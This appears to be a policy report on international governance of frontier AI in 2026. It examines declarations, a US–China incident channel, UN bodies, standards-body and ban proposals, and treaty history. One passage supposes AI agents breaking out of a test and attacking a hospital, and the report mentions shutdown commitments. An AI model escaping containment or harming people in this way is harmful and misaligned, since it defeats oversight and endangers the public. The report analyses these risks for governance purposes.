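China's government took the opposite position in its response to the Security Council, according to the Center on International Cooperation. It says it wants more international cooperation on AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit a few months later. China offered Shanghai as the headquarters. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and said China would share its experience and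 products, especially with poorer countries.

Of the functions Maas and Villalobos list, the proposed Chinese organisation would mostly perform coordination and the sharing of benefits. The September call is mainly about safety standards and verification. A government could support both, but the Chinese proposal would not require the organisation to inspect anyone.

China has made this proposal while refusing to slow down. The two positions are consistent, because China gives up little by sharing models and may win friends, whereas a pause now would leave it behind the United States. Chinese leaders could also reasonably ask why they should stop while American chip restrictions remain. But an organisation based in Shanghai, even one with a strong charter and many members, would not govern American companies unless the United States joined. It would more likely become one side of the split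 between safety rules and access rules that Villalobos and Maas warned about.

### The US–China incident channel

American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November.

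The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said each government would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of AI. But a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

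The notification convention that governments adopted after Chernobyl shows how much is missing:

| | Notification convention (1986) | US–China channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents | Releases that may cross a border and could affect safety there | "Serious" ones, with no public definition |
| Who gets the warning | The IAEA and the countries at risk | The other government |
| What it must contain | A list of facts, including time, place and cause | Nothing public |
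| Contact point | Available at all hours | Nothing public |
| Legal basis | A treaty | No formal agreement from the summit |

If an American company's AI agents broke out of a test next month and attacked a Chinese hospital, the company would first have to notice and then tell Washington, which no federal law requires it to do. An official would have to decide whether the attack was serious enough to report to Beijing, perhaps while others argued that a warning would reveal what the company was building. If the warning did reach Beijing, Chinese officials would have to believe that the attack was an accident. Regular contact would help most at this last step, because governments that have already discussed testing methods can judge an explanation better.

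Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in the week of 16 November, but left their agreement on human control of military decisions out of the written statements. So far the talks have produced a channel and a dialogue that have no public rules. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What the UN bodies can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, one of which is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's forty experts serve as individuals and review existing research. They publish shorter briefs and an annual report, which the founding resolution requires to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel cannot demand documents from companies or inspect data centres. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

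The panel's first brief came out on 21 September, the same day as the Finnish and Norwegian call. It gave every government the same account of the Hugging Face attack, which matters for countries that can't investigate such incidents themselves. But the panel depends on what others disclose. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes the secretary-general, António Guterres, inviting experts from frontier companies to engage with the panel.

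The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a series of meetings for governments, companies and researchers. At its launch in September 2025, the European Union (2025) called it a milestone in international cooperation. Participants can compare policies, and the chairs summarize the discussion, but the Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Its mandate excludes military uses, as does that of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

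Like the UN's AI panel, the Montreal Protocol's expert panels have no power over companies, but they report to members who can vote to tighten the treaty's limits. The AI panel is not attached to such a treaty. Its work could still make one easier to write, because governments would at least share a description of the problem. That should not be hard to arrange politically, given how much attention AI now gets. In the General Assembly's 2026 debate, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

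### Two declarations in November

President Emmanuel Macron of France held a remote meeting of governments and companies on 9 November. In the resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and align how they classify incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". The declaration is voluntary, but on this point it goes further than the Council of Europe's convention, a treaty that mostly leaves out those stages.

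The list of signatories grew during the day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch version lists nine companies and nine countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face signed, but neither list includes Google, Meta or any Chinese company.

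The organisers gained three important states that had stayed out of the September call, Britain, France and Japan, but they also asked for less. The Paris text mentions the September call, but instead of a new institution, its signatories offer to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries might monitor models in different ways. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

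Six days later, the United States signed its own declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) describes the declaration's aim as protecting the technology, energy and transport that advanced AI needs.

| | Call for Control | Paris declaration | San Francisco declaration |
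|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September | 9 November | 15 November |
| Led by | Finland and Norway | France | United States |
| Signed by | 20 states, European Commission | 9 states, 9 companies | 10 states |
| Main subject | Control of frontier models | Testing, shutdowns, incident reports | Secure supply chains |
| New body | UN members should explore one | Perhaps a "cooperation mechanism" | Working groups |

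Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the first declaration and the third, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two. The American group could matter a great deal to any later treaty. South Korea and Japan are important to the chip industry, and the Netherlands was expected to sign within days. Together with the United States, these countries could enforce the chip restrictions that a trade measure would need. For now they are cooperating to secure the supply of chips, which mostly helps their own AI industries grow.

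Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 may be the next chance to bring these efforts together. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI.

### A standards body or a ban

Robert Trager, a political scientist at the University of Oxford, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026 that a binding treaty on AI is out of reach for now. Trager proposes a standards body like those for finance and other industries. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Trager and colleagues, set out a similar design in detail, drawing on the agencies for civil aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

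The Task Force is the most useful example because it has no treaty. The G7 founded it in 1989, and its recommendations are not legally binding. Its members send teams to examine one another's laws and practices, then publish the results. Countries with serious failings go on a public "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a black list, and foreign banks become more cautious about dealing with them. An International Monetary Fund study by Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average.

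An AI version could work like this:

1. Experts from member governments agree on a standard, for example that companies must test a model for hacking ability before anyone outside the test team uses it.
2. Each government writes the standard into its own law and enforces it on its own companies.
3. Teams from other members check whether the government is really doing so.
4. The body certifies the country or publishes its failings.
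5. Members restrict trade with countries that fail.

In the 2023 design, members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries specialised AI chips. The body would certify countries, not companies, so no international official would give orders to an American firm.

This answers much of the sovereignty objection. It also avoids the wait for ratification, and experts can revise a standard much faster than governments can amend a treaty. Such a body could start with the Paris signatories' promises on evaluation and incident reports.

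The weakness of the Financial Action Task Force is that powerful members can ignore it. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant on a rule about identifying the real owners of companies, but never put it on a list. Grey-listing hurts because countries need access to banks in New York and London. An AI body would need similar leverage over the United States and China, which is hard to imagine because those two countries have the models and most of the computing capacity, so the sanctions would mainly fall on countries that were never going to build dangerous AI.

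People who want a treaty banning superintelligence also disagree with Trager about what standards can achieve. Rules against money laundering work if most banks follow them most of the time, but a standard that most AI developers meet isn't enough if a single failure could be fatal, as MIRI's researchers believe. Nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, so nobody can write a standard for doing it. Supporters of a ban could add that certification might make a dangerous race look responsible.

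Supporters of a standards body can reply that a ban needs the consent of the two governments least willing to give it, and that it also requires checks on chips that may take years to develop. They can also cite the IAEA's 1985 reporting guidelines, which became the basis of a treaty after Chernobyl. A standards body could prepare similar guidelines for testing and incident reports. It would be much less likely to prepare a ban, because governments that can't agree to stop will not have asked its experts to work out how to do so.

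## What made agreement fast, and what speed cost

A standards body's guidelines could become the text of a later treaty, as the IAEA's did after Chernobyl. This process has taken very different lengths of time, and the resulting treaties have had very different powers. The table ranks the cases by the time from the first formal proposal to entry into force.

| Agreement | Proposed | Signed | In force | Consent needed | Strongest power | First used |
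|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | May 1986 | Sept 1986 | Oct 1986 (5 months) | Any 3 states | IAEA passes on warnings | – |
| UN Charter | Oct 1944 | June 1945 | Oct 1945 (12 months) | 5 named states, majority of the rest | Ordering sanctions | 1966, after 21 years |
| Partial Test Ban | Aug 1962 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 (13 months) | 3 named states | No institution | – |
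| US Constitution | Sept 1786 | Sept 1787 | June 1788 (21 months) | Any 9 of 13 | Taxing people directly | 1789, after 13 months |
| Coal and Steel Community | May 1950 | April 1951 | July 1952 (26 months) | All 6 | Taxing and fining companies | 1953, after 5 months |
| Intelsat, interim | July 1961 | Aug 1964 | Aug 1964 (37 months) | Any 2 | Running shared satellites | 1965, after 8 months |
| IAEA Statute | Dec 1953 | Oct 1956 | July 1957 (43 months) | 18, including 3 of 5 named | Reporting violators to the Security Council | 1991, after 34 years |
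| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Aug 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 (54 months) | 3 named states, 40 others | Inspecting members' nuclear material | 1972, after 2 years |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 (over 5 years) | 11, with two thirds of CFC use | Tightening limits by vote | 1990, after 18 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Dec 2021 | Sept 2024 | Not yet | 5, including 3 Council members | Making recommendations | – |
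| European Defence Community | Oct 1950 | May 1952 | Never | All 6 | Commanding a common army | – |
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | Never | Never | In practice, the United States and Soviet Union | Owning the dangerous plants | – |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Nov 2025 | – | – | United States and China | Banning large training runs | – |

The ranking depends heavily on the starting dates. The UN Charter took almost four years if we count from the serious drafting in Washington in early 1942. The Montreal Protocol took only two years from the start of talks in December 1986, but the Nordic countries had proposed limits on CFCs in 1983.

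The last column separates institutions that could act alone from those that needed the great powers' support each time. The Coal and Steel Community, Intelsat, the new American government and the members of the Montreal Protocol all used their main power within eighteen months. The Security Council took twenty-one years to order its first sanctions, against Southern Rhodesia. A power that goes unused for years hasn't necessarily failed, because the threat of using it may be enough. But the IAEA reported no violators for thirty-four years, and the first it reported was Iraq, whose secret programme its inspectors had missed.

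### Seven conditions for a fast agreement

The three quickest agreements were worked out during or shortly after the Second World War, the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl, and Wilkinson and colleagues expect an agreement on AI to need a crisis too. However, the Baruch Plan failed even though it came ten months after Hiroshima, and so did the Defence Community, which was a response to the Korean War. Covid-19 has not yet produced a treaty in force. Intelsat and the IAEA were founded without a comparable disaster.

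A shock seems to speed up signing a treaty much more than ratifying it. Elsig and Milewicz's *The Politics of Treaty Signature* describes a UN convention against financing terrorism that had been open for signature since December 1999. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its signatories rose from 42 to 131, but many of them were slow to ratify. The Security Council probably caused part of the rush, because in September 2001 it ordered every state to outlaw such financing and urged them all to join the convention. The paper also reports that, across 52 treaties from 1990 to 2005, countries that were more involved in the negotiations signed more readily but did not ratify faster, because diplomats want a result from their work and parliaments take no part in that work.

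A draft prepared in advance has a better record. All five of the quickest agreements began from one, though Schuman's was a short declaration that still took eleven months to turn into a treaty. A draft is clearly not enough, because Baruch also had a detailed plan and it was never adopted. Who writes the draft may matter too. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) examined 168 negotiations and found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, talks tended to be longer on security and shorter on everything else. The IAEA's quick work in 1986 fits that pattern. A frontier AI treaty would probably count as security, so a UN draft could slow it down.

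The number of countries also affects speed. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose (2012) studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that talks averaged 28 months and lasted longer when more countries took part. But experts from sixty-two countries drafted the Chernobyl conventions in four weeks, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which named only three essential states, took more than four years. Speed depends more on how many states can stop the agreement and whether any of them wants to, as when two states defeated the Baruch Plan.

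A rule that lets willing states start without the others removes some of that power. It helped the American Constitution, Intelsat and the accident convention. The UN and the Coal and Steel Community did not need it, because every state they needed was already willing. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a very low threshold for starting but has not yet entered into force, which suggests that a low threshold can't make up for weak reasons to join.

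It also helps if a leading state is willing to spend money or give up an advantage. The United States provided 61 per cent of Intelsat's money, and France gave up control of its own mines to get a say over Germany's. Richer members of the Montreal Protocol paid poorer ones. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017), in *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, found that promises of assistance clearly increase participation in environmental treaties. The notification convention and the test ban needed no such sacrifice because they placed little burden on their members.

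Benefits for members, or losses for outsiders, explain much of the Montreal Protocol's growth and Rhode Island's eventual decision to join. Barrett et al. (2024) give another example in MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships. Its members admit only ships that meet certain technical standards to their ports, so each new member gives shipowners more reason to comply. These incentives seem to have mattered more for attracting later members than for founding agreements. The test ban and the accident convention were both agreed quickly, though neither penalized outsiders.

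Founders must also win over the people who ratify, or go around them. Roosevelt courted the Senate for two years, and Kennedy won its approval for the test ban partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests. The American framers bypassed the state legislatures, and Intelsat needed no Senate vote. The Defence Community and American membership of the League failed at ratification. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, followed 220 environmental treaties in about 160 countries from 1950 to 2000. They found ratification less likely where the constitution requires more than a simple majority in the legislature, as it does in the United States.

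The Baruch Plan followed a shock, had a draft and a leading state, and needed agreement from only two essential parties. It still failed, because it offered the Soviet Union very little and Stalin lost almost nothing by refusing. Shocks and drafts speed up a bargain that the essential states already want or can be paid to accept, but they probably do much less without one.

### What the quick agreements left out

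Most of the fast agreements required little of their members or put off the hardest question. The notification convention covered only reporting, and its binding duties excluded nuclear weapons. The test ban permitted underground tests. The UN Charter left the supply of armed forces to later agreements that no member ever made. Intelsat's founders could launch satellites in 1965 because they had postponed deciding who would control the system permanently.

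The American Constitution and the Coal and Steel Community are exceptions to this pattern. Each created an authority that could tax people or companies directly, and each was in force within about two years. Both had other drawbacks, since the framers won southern support by protecting slavery, and the Community covered only two industries and started without Britain. In both cases the founders could at first proceed without whoever objected most, but the Defence Community could not proceed without France.

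Slow negotiations do not guarantee a deep agreement, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the Council of Europe's AI convention show. Long talks often reflect disagreement, which governments may settle by weakening the text. However, *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* reports that deeper trade agreements take longer both to negotiate and to ratify.

Postponing a question worked when the treaty fixed how and when members would return to it. The Montreal Protocol required expert reviews at least every four years and let members tighten the limits by vote. Intelsat's interim agreement set a date for a conference on permanent terms, and those terms came into force three years late. The UN Charter gave no date for the agreements on armed forces, and the parties to the partial test ban promised only to keep negotiating a comprehensive one. The comprehensive treaty followed thirty-three years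 later and is still not in force. Montreal's members also had cheap substitutes for CFCs, so procedure was not the only difference.

An end date can also shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compared a random sample of agreements and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one and other short-term agreements. The proposed explanation is that bad terms do more harm the longer they last, so governments hold out for better ones. Some of the difference may also arise because states in a hurry choose short agreements. Finke's proposal that AI limits expire after five years should still be easier to agree on than MIRI's treaty, which has no end date. But members would have to negotiate again when the limits expire, and by then one of them may be much stronger.

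### Do treaties work once they exist?

Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer, and colleagues published the broadest test of this in 2022. According to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, reported their results fully enough to combine. The team put the results on a common statistical scale and averaged them by subject.

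Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, while provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. Treaties from larger negotiating forums tended to have weaker effects. Treaty effects were larger around the time of signing than after ratification or entry into force.

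For AI, the result on oversight is the most uncomfortable, because most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" offer inspections and reports. But an average across such different treaties can hide some that work, and Fuhrmann and Lupu found an effect for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Statistical studies also have trouble detecting the effects of treaties meant to prevent very rare events. If a treaty stops a nuclear war that would otherwise have happened once in a century, the data may show no difference.

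The finding on enforcement has a different problem, which is that treaties with enforcement may differ from the others in more than their enforcement clauses. Koremenos (2016) uses a random sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, to avoid studying only famous treaties, and argues in *The Continent of International Law* that states fit a treaty's design to the problem. Countries agreeing on a technical standard have no reason to cheat once they have picked one, so they need no punishments. Countries cutting pollution can gain by letting others do the work, so they should want a third party to judge and punish. If states do choose designs this way, adding an enforcement clause to an AI treaty might not make it work.

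The institutions in this report are also unusual compared with the sample, where the average agreement creates no new intergovernmental body. Just over half of the agreements have some form of monitoring, and those that provide for punishment usually leave it to an existing organisation. Almost half of economic and human rights agreements have formal punishments, but far fewer security agreements do. Among disarmament agreements, 63 per cent give an international organisation a formal part in monitoring, against less than a quarter of other security agreements. An AI treaty with inspectors would therefore be fairly normal for disarmament, but one with real penalties would be unusual.

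### Do strict terms keep states out?

Spilker and Koubi found that states were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, meaning those with precise duties, monitoring or enforcement, and procedures for disputes. Bernauer and colleagues, working in the same research group, found that specific obligations reduced participation, monitoring and enforcement did not, and procedures for settling disputes increased it. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Spilker and Koubi combined all three features into a single measure, so the precise duties could account for most of the deterrent effect.

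Newer research on weapons treaties partly supports this. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) found that from 1976 to 2020, states were slower to join disarmament treaties with strong obligations but faster to join those that were precise and delegated more authority. Precision and delegation may help because a government giving up weapons wants to know exactly what its rivals must do and who will check. Rivalry between states also slowed ratification, which is a concern for an AI treaty that depends on the United States and China.

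Taken together, these studies make me doubt that dropping the inspectors from an AI treaty would win many members.

### How long institutions last

An institution that is successfully founded may not last. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, counted 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, no longer existed. About a fifth of those had ended within ten years of their founding, and half within twenty.

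| How they ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor replaced them | 61 |
| Members dissolved them | 58 |
| They faded into inactivity | 48 |
| They merged with or joined another body | 40 |
| Their treaty expired | 4 |

The Coal and Steel Community, which ended in 2002, is one of the four that expired. Replacing an institution isn't always a loss, as when the UN succeeded the League. When Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted successions and mergers as survival, security organisations were about 80 per cent more likely to end at any given time than economic ones, and technical or scientific bodies were less than half as likely to end as economic ones. An AI institution could resemble either a technical body or a security organisation, depending on whether it mostly sets testing standards or mostly polices rivals.

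In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study, organisations with more members lasted longer. This complicates the case for starting with a small club, which may agree sooner but be more fragile. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out that successful organisations also attract members, so size may be partly a result of survival. The study did not measure how quickly governments founded each body, so it doesn't show whether haste shortens an organisation's life.

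Later research softens the picture for prominent institutions. *The Death of Major International Organizations* found that major organisations die at much lower rates than minor ones, though twenty-one have died since 1815. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* found that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave. But the exit of a region's dominant power went with survival, and many such powers came back, often after reforms. An AI body might therefore outlive an American withdrawal, though with no authority over American companies in the meantime. Wars and other outside shocks remain among the main causes of death, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations?*

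### The conditions for AI in December 2026

| Condition | Does it hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A recent shock | Partly | The attack on Hugging Face alarmed governments but did limited harm |
| A draft ready beforehand | Partly | Researchers have written full treaties, but the declarations of 2026 contain no treaty text |
| Few essential parties | Yes | The United States and China, though either can block an agreement |
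| A leading state willing to pay | No | Washington rejects global governance, and Beijing will share models but not slow down |
| Gains for joiners or losses for outsiders | Not yet | Chip exports could serve, but the United States already restricts China's supply |
| A rule that lets the willing start | Of little use | The states that signed the September call have no frontier companies |
| Ratifiers won over early | No | A treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, and the administration opposes such an institution |

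These answers apply to a limit on AI development. A duty to report serious incidents looks much easier. It would require little of either government, the 1986 convention provides a model text, and the president could probably accept it without the Senate, as with Intelsat. Its weakness, as with the 1986 convention, is that the country that had the accident would decide whether to report it.

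## What a single founding episode can and cannot prove

Many proposals for an AI institution rest on one earlier success. Guerreschi starts from the Philadelphia convention and MacAskill from Intelsat, and both argue that what worked then could work for AI. Such arguments are weak because people usually pick the case for its success, several possible causes were present at once, the same events can support opposite lessons, and a copy may lack the conditions that kept the original going.

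### Picking a success because it succeeded

Suppose two theories about constitutional conventions look equally likely. Under the optimistic theory, 60 per cent of conventions produce a working institution, and under the pessimistic theory, 20 per cent do. Someone draws one convention at random from a list of every attempt and finds that it succeeded. A success is three times as likely under the optimistic theory, so the probability of that theory rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

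People who cite a precedent usually look through history for a convention that succeeded. They would find one under either theory, because even a method that fails four times in five sometimes succeeds. Finding one therefore leaves the probability of the hopeful theory at 50 per cent.

This assumes a long history to search. If there were only a few attempts, finding a success is still some evidence:

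| Attempts to search | Chance of finding a success, hopeful theory | Chance of finding a success, gloomy theory | Hopeful theory after finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 3 | 94% | 49% | 66% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 89% | 53% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 50% |

Failures can reverse the conclusion. If four conventions drawn at random include one success and three failures, that mix has a weight of 0.6 × 0.4³ = 0.0384 under the hopeful theory and 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1024 under the gloomy theory. The hopeful theory's probability falls to 0.0384 ÷ (0.0384 + 0.1024), or about 27 per cent.

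The Philadelphia convention is better known than similar attempts that did not clearly succeed. In 1754 delegates from seven colonies met at Albany and approved Benjamin Franklin's plan for a union, which the colonial assemblies turned down. The Annapolis meeting of 1786 settled nothing. A European convention drafted a constitution for the EU in 2002 and 2003, and French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. Only one of these four attempts clearly succeeded, but they don't give a reliable success rate, because they aren't a random sample and Annapolis led directly to Philadelphia. A fair count would need a rule for what counts as an attempt, set before anyone looked at the results.

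Studying several cases doesn't remove the bias if all of them are successes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI from five security agreements, including the one behind the IAEA. Comparing them can show how inspections and voting rules differ, but not why governments reached these agreements and failed to reach others. Koremenos's random sample of treaties also leaves out failed negotiations. Al Ramiah and colleagues call the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for AI rules with real enforcement. An estimate of how often governments keep such bans should also include the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

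### Many causes at once

Even with a random sample of foundings, we still would not know which feature made a founding work. Historians have offered rival explanations of the 1787 Philadelphia convention for more than a century. The convention had secret talks, an early draft and a rule that nine states were enough to ratify, so someone who favours any one of these can cite it as support.

Adding cases helps less than one might expect. Seven conditions that can each be present or absent make 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and thirteen agreements can cover at most thirteen of them. Some conditions also tend to occur together. Governments that badly want an agreement are more likely to prepare a draft and to offer money, so researchers may credit the draft with an effect that came from the governments' motivation.

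A closely matched pair of founding episodes is more useful than a single one. The Coal and Steel Community and the Defence Community had the same six founders and much the same institutions, so the founders' shared history can't explain why only one took effect, which leaves fewer explanations to choose between.

A single case can refute a sweeping claim. Intelsat, for example, refutes the idea that governments found institutions only after a disaster. But one case is much weaker evidence of what usually happens.

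### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

American officials argued over precedents when they decided to fight in Vietnam. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) concludes from interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents that these precedents shaped the decisions and did not just help to justify them. The most important were Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938; Korea, where the United States fought off an invasion of the South that began in 1950; and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954.

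*Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) lists six things Khong thinks analogies help policymakers do: define a situation, judge what is at stake, find a response, predict whether it will succeed, decide whether it is right and see its dangers. The Korean War analogy did most of these things in the case of Vietnam. It made the war there look like an invasion from the north, suggested sending troops and gave hope of success. It also pointed to the danger that China might join in, which in Khong's account helps explain why President Johnson escalated gradually.

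Opponents of escalation could cite Korea too. American troops had saved the South, but China had entered the war and it had ended in stalemate. *Americanizing The Vietnam War*, a teaching case, asks students to play Johnson's adviser Clark Clifford and explain why there were so many contradictory "lessons of Korea". Forty years later, both sides of the Iraq war debate cited Vietnam. Critics called Iraq another Vietnam, while President Bush used Vietnam in 2007 to argue against withdrawing.

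Mumford argues that since 2001 politicians have increasingly chosen analogies to justify what their ideology already favoured. Mumford's examples show that this happens, but not that it has become more common. One is from 1956, when the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, compared Egypt's leader to Hitler. Khong's evidence is stronger because it includes private documents, in which officials had less reason to perform for the public, though it covers only one set of decisions. Both findings could apply to AI. A precedent might mislead people who sincerely trust it, and people might also use one to justify a plan they had already chosen.

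### Listing likenesses and differences

Ernest May, a historian at Harvard, complained in the 1970s that policymakers tend to take the first analogy that comes to mind without checking whether it fits. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), May and Richard Neustadt proposed a remedy, which Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, recommends to military planners:

1. Write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation.
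2. For each analogy, list its likenesses to the present and its differences. May wanted more discussion if anyone could not name at least three of each.
3. Ask what new evidence would change a presumption.

The list of differences between the old case and the new one matters most because, according to *The Role of Analogies in Crisis Decision Making*, an analogy tends to make people stop looking for information early and underestimate those differences.

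Suppose a government wants to base a treaty on reporting AI incidents on the convention that followed Chernobyl. It is known that the United States and China have agreed on a channel for such reports. It is unclear which incidents count. Officials presume that companies will tell their own governments when something goes wrong, and proof that a company had hidden a serious incident would undermine that. The comparison might look like this:

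| | Nuclear accidents, 1986 | AI incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Harm can cross borders | Harm can cross borders |
| Likeness | Reporting costs little until there is an accident | Reporting costs little until there is an incident |
| Likeness | A recent accident had alarmed governments | The Hugging Face attack alarmed governments |
| Difference | Other countries could detect the fallout | Other countries might not notice a stolen model |
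| Difference | The IAEA had already published guidelines on what to report | Governments have no agreed definition of a serious incident |
| Difference | The Soviet state ran its own reactors | Private companies run most frontier models |

The three similarities and three differences affect different parts of the argument, so counting them doesn't settle the question. The similarities suggest that governments could agree quickly, although the missing definition would slow them down. The other two differences make it less likely that warnings would arrive once the treaty existed. Chernobyl is therefore decent evidence that governments could conclude an AI reporting treaty, but much weaker evidence that the treaty would work.

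A list of differences can also help people dismiss an unwelcome comparison. A White House memorandum of 30 June 1965, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*, examined whether the French defeat was "a useful analogy" for the American position. It stressed that France had been fighting a national independence movement to restore colonial rule. That difference was real, but both countries faced an opponent willing to fight for longer than they were, and the last American combat troops left in 1973 without having won.

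Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers questioned historical analogies and dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, while a comparison with Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor helped turn Kennedy against an immediate air strike. Donato accepts that it would be simplistic to credit this use of history with defusing the crisis. Neustadt and May also chose an episode that ended well, and Kennedy's advisers could not have been following a method published twenty-four years later.

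### How AI researchers use nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews forty-three works that draw on nuclear history, the most popular precedent for AI, to give advice about AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for work in English, and followed up the references. The review excludes works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendation. The forty-three works cover four subjects: the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety regulation within one country.

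The review's main finding is that many uses of the analogy don't require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike:

- **Concepts.** Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory of nuclear deterrence to a world in which rival states could sabotage one another's AI projects. The theory also helps to specify how the two situations differ.
- **Warnings.** Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and expect rivals to reject AI plans that do the same. Discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful too.
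- **Imagination.** Between 1944 and 1951 serious people proposed giving the most dangerous technology in the world to an international body. That makes equally radical AI proposals easier to discuss.

The review also shows how much lessons from one episode can vary. Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep nuclear fission research secret before the bomb existed, and found limited or ambiguous success. Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI secrets would leak even under wartime security, so nobody should postpone safety research in the hope of a long secret lead. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage both careful decision-making and the trust that cooperation needs. All three may be right about the 1940s, but together they give little clear guidance to a company deciding whether to hide its methods.

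Most works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the idea's limits, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the lack of a shared shock like Hiroshima. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the idea against the objections that countries disagree about AI's risks, that software is intangible and that the IAEA has failed. It argues that summits and scientific reports will help build agreement. It points out that the IAEA's first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 of the 193 UN members now belong to the agency. This is a good reply to people who compare a new AI body with today's IAEA. But the IAEA's safeguards took decades to expand, and there may not be that much time for AI.

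Hatz's review covers studies that draw lessons from nuclear history, and people who think the analogy with AI is useless seldom write such studies. The review can therefore show how researchers use nuclear history but not whether their advice is sound. Hatz also reports that some of the studies caution that there is only one nuclear history and nobody can see how it would have gone otherwise.

### What one case is good for

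The Coal and Steel Community proves that governments can let an international body tax companies directly, because one success is enough to show that something is possible. This holds even though people remember the Community because it succeeded. But the proof covers only the case of six neighbouring countries pooling two industries.

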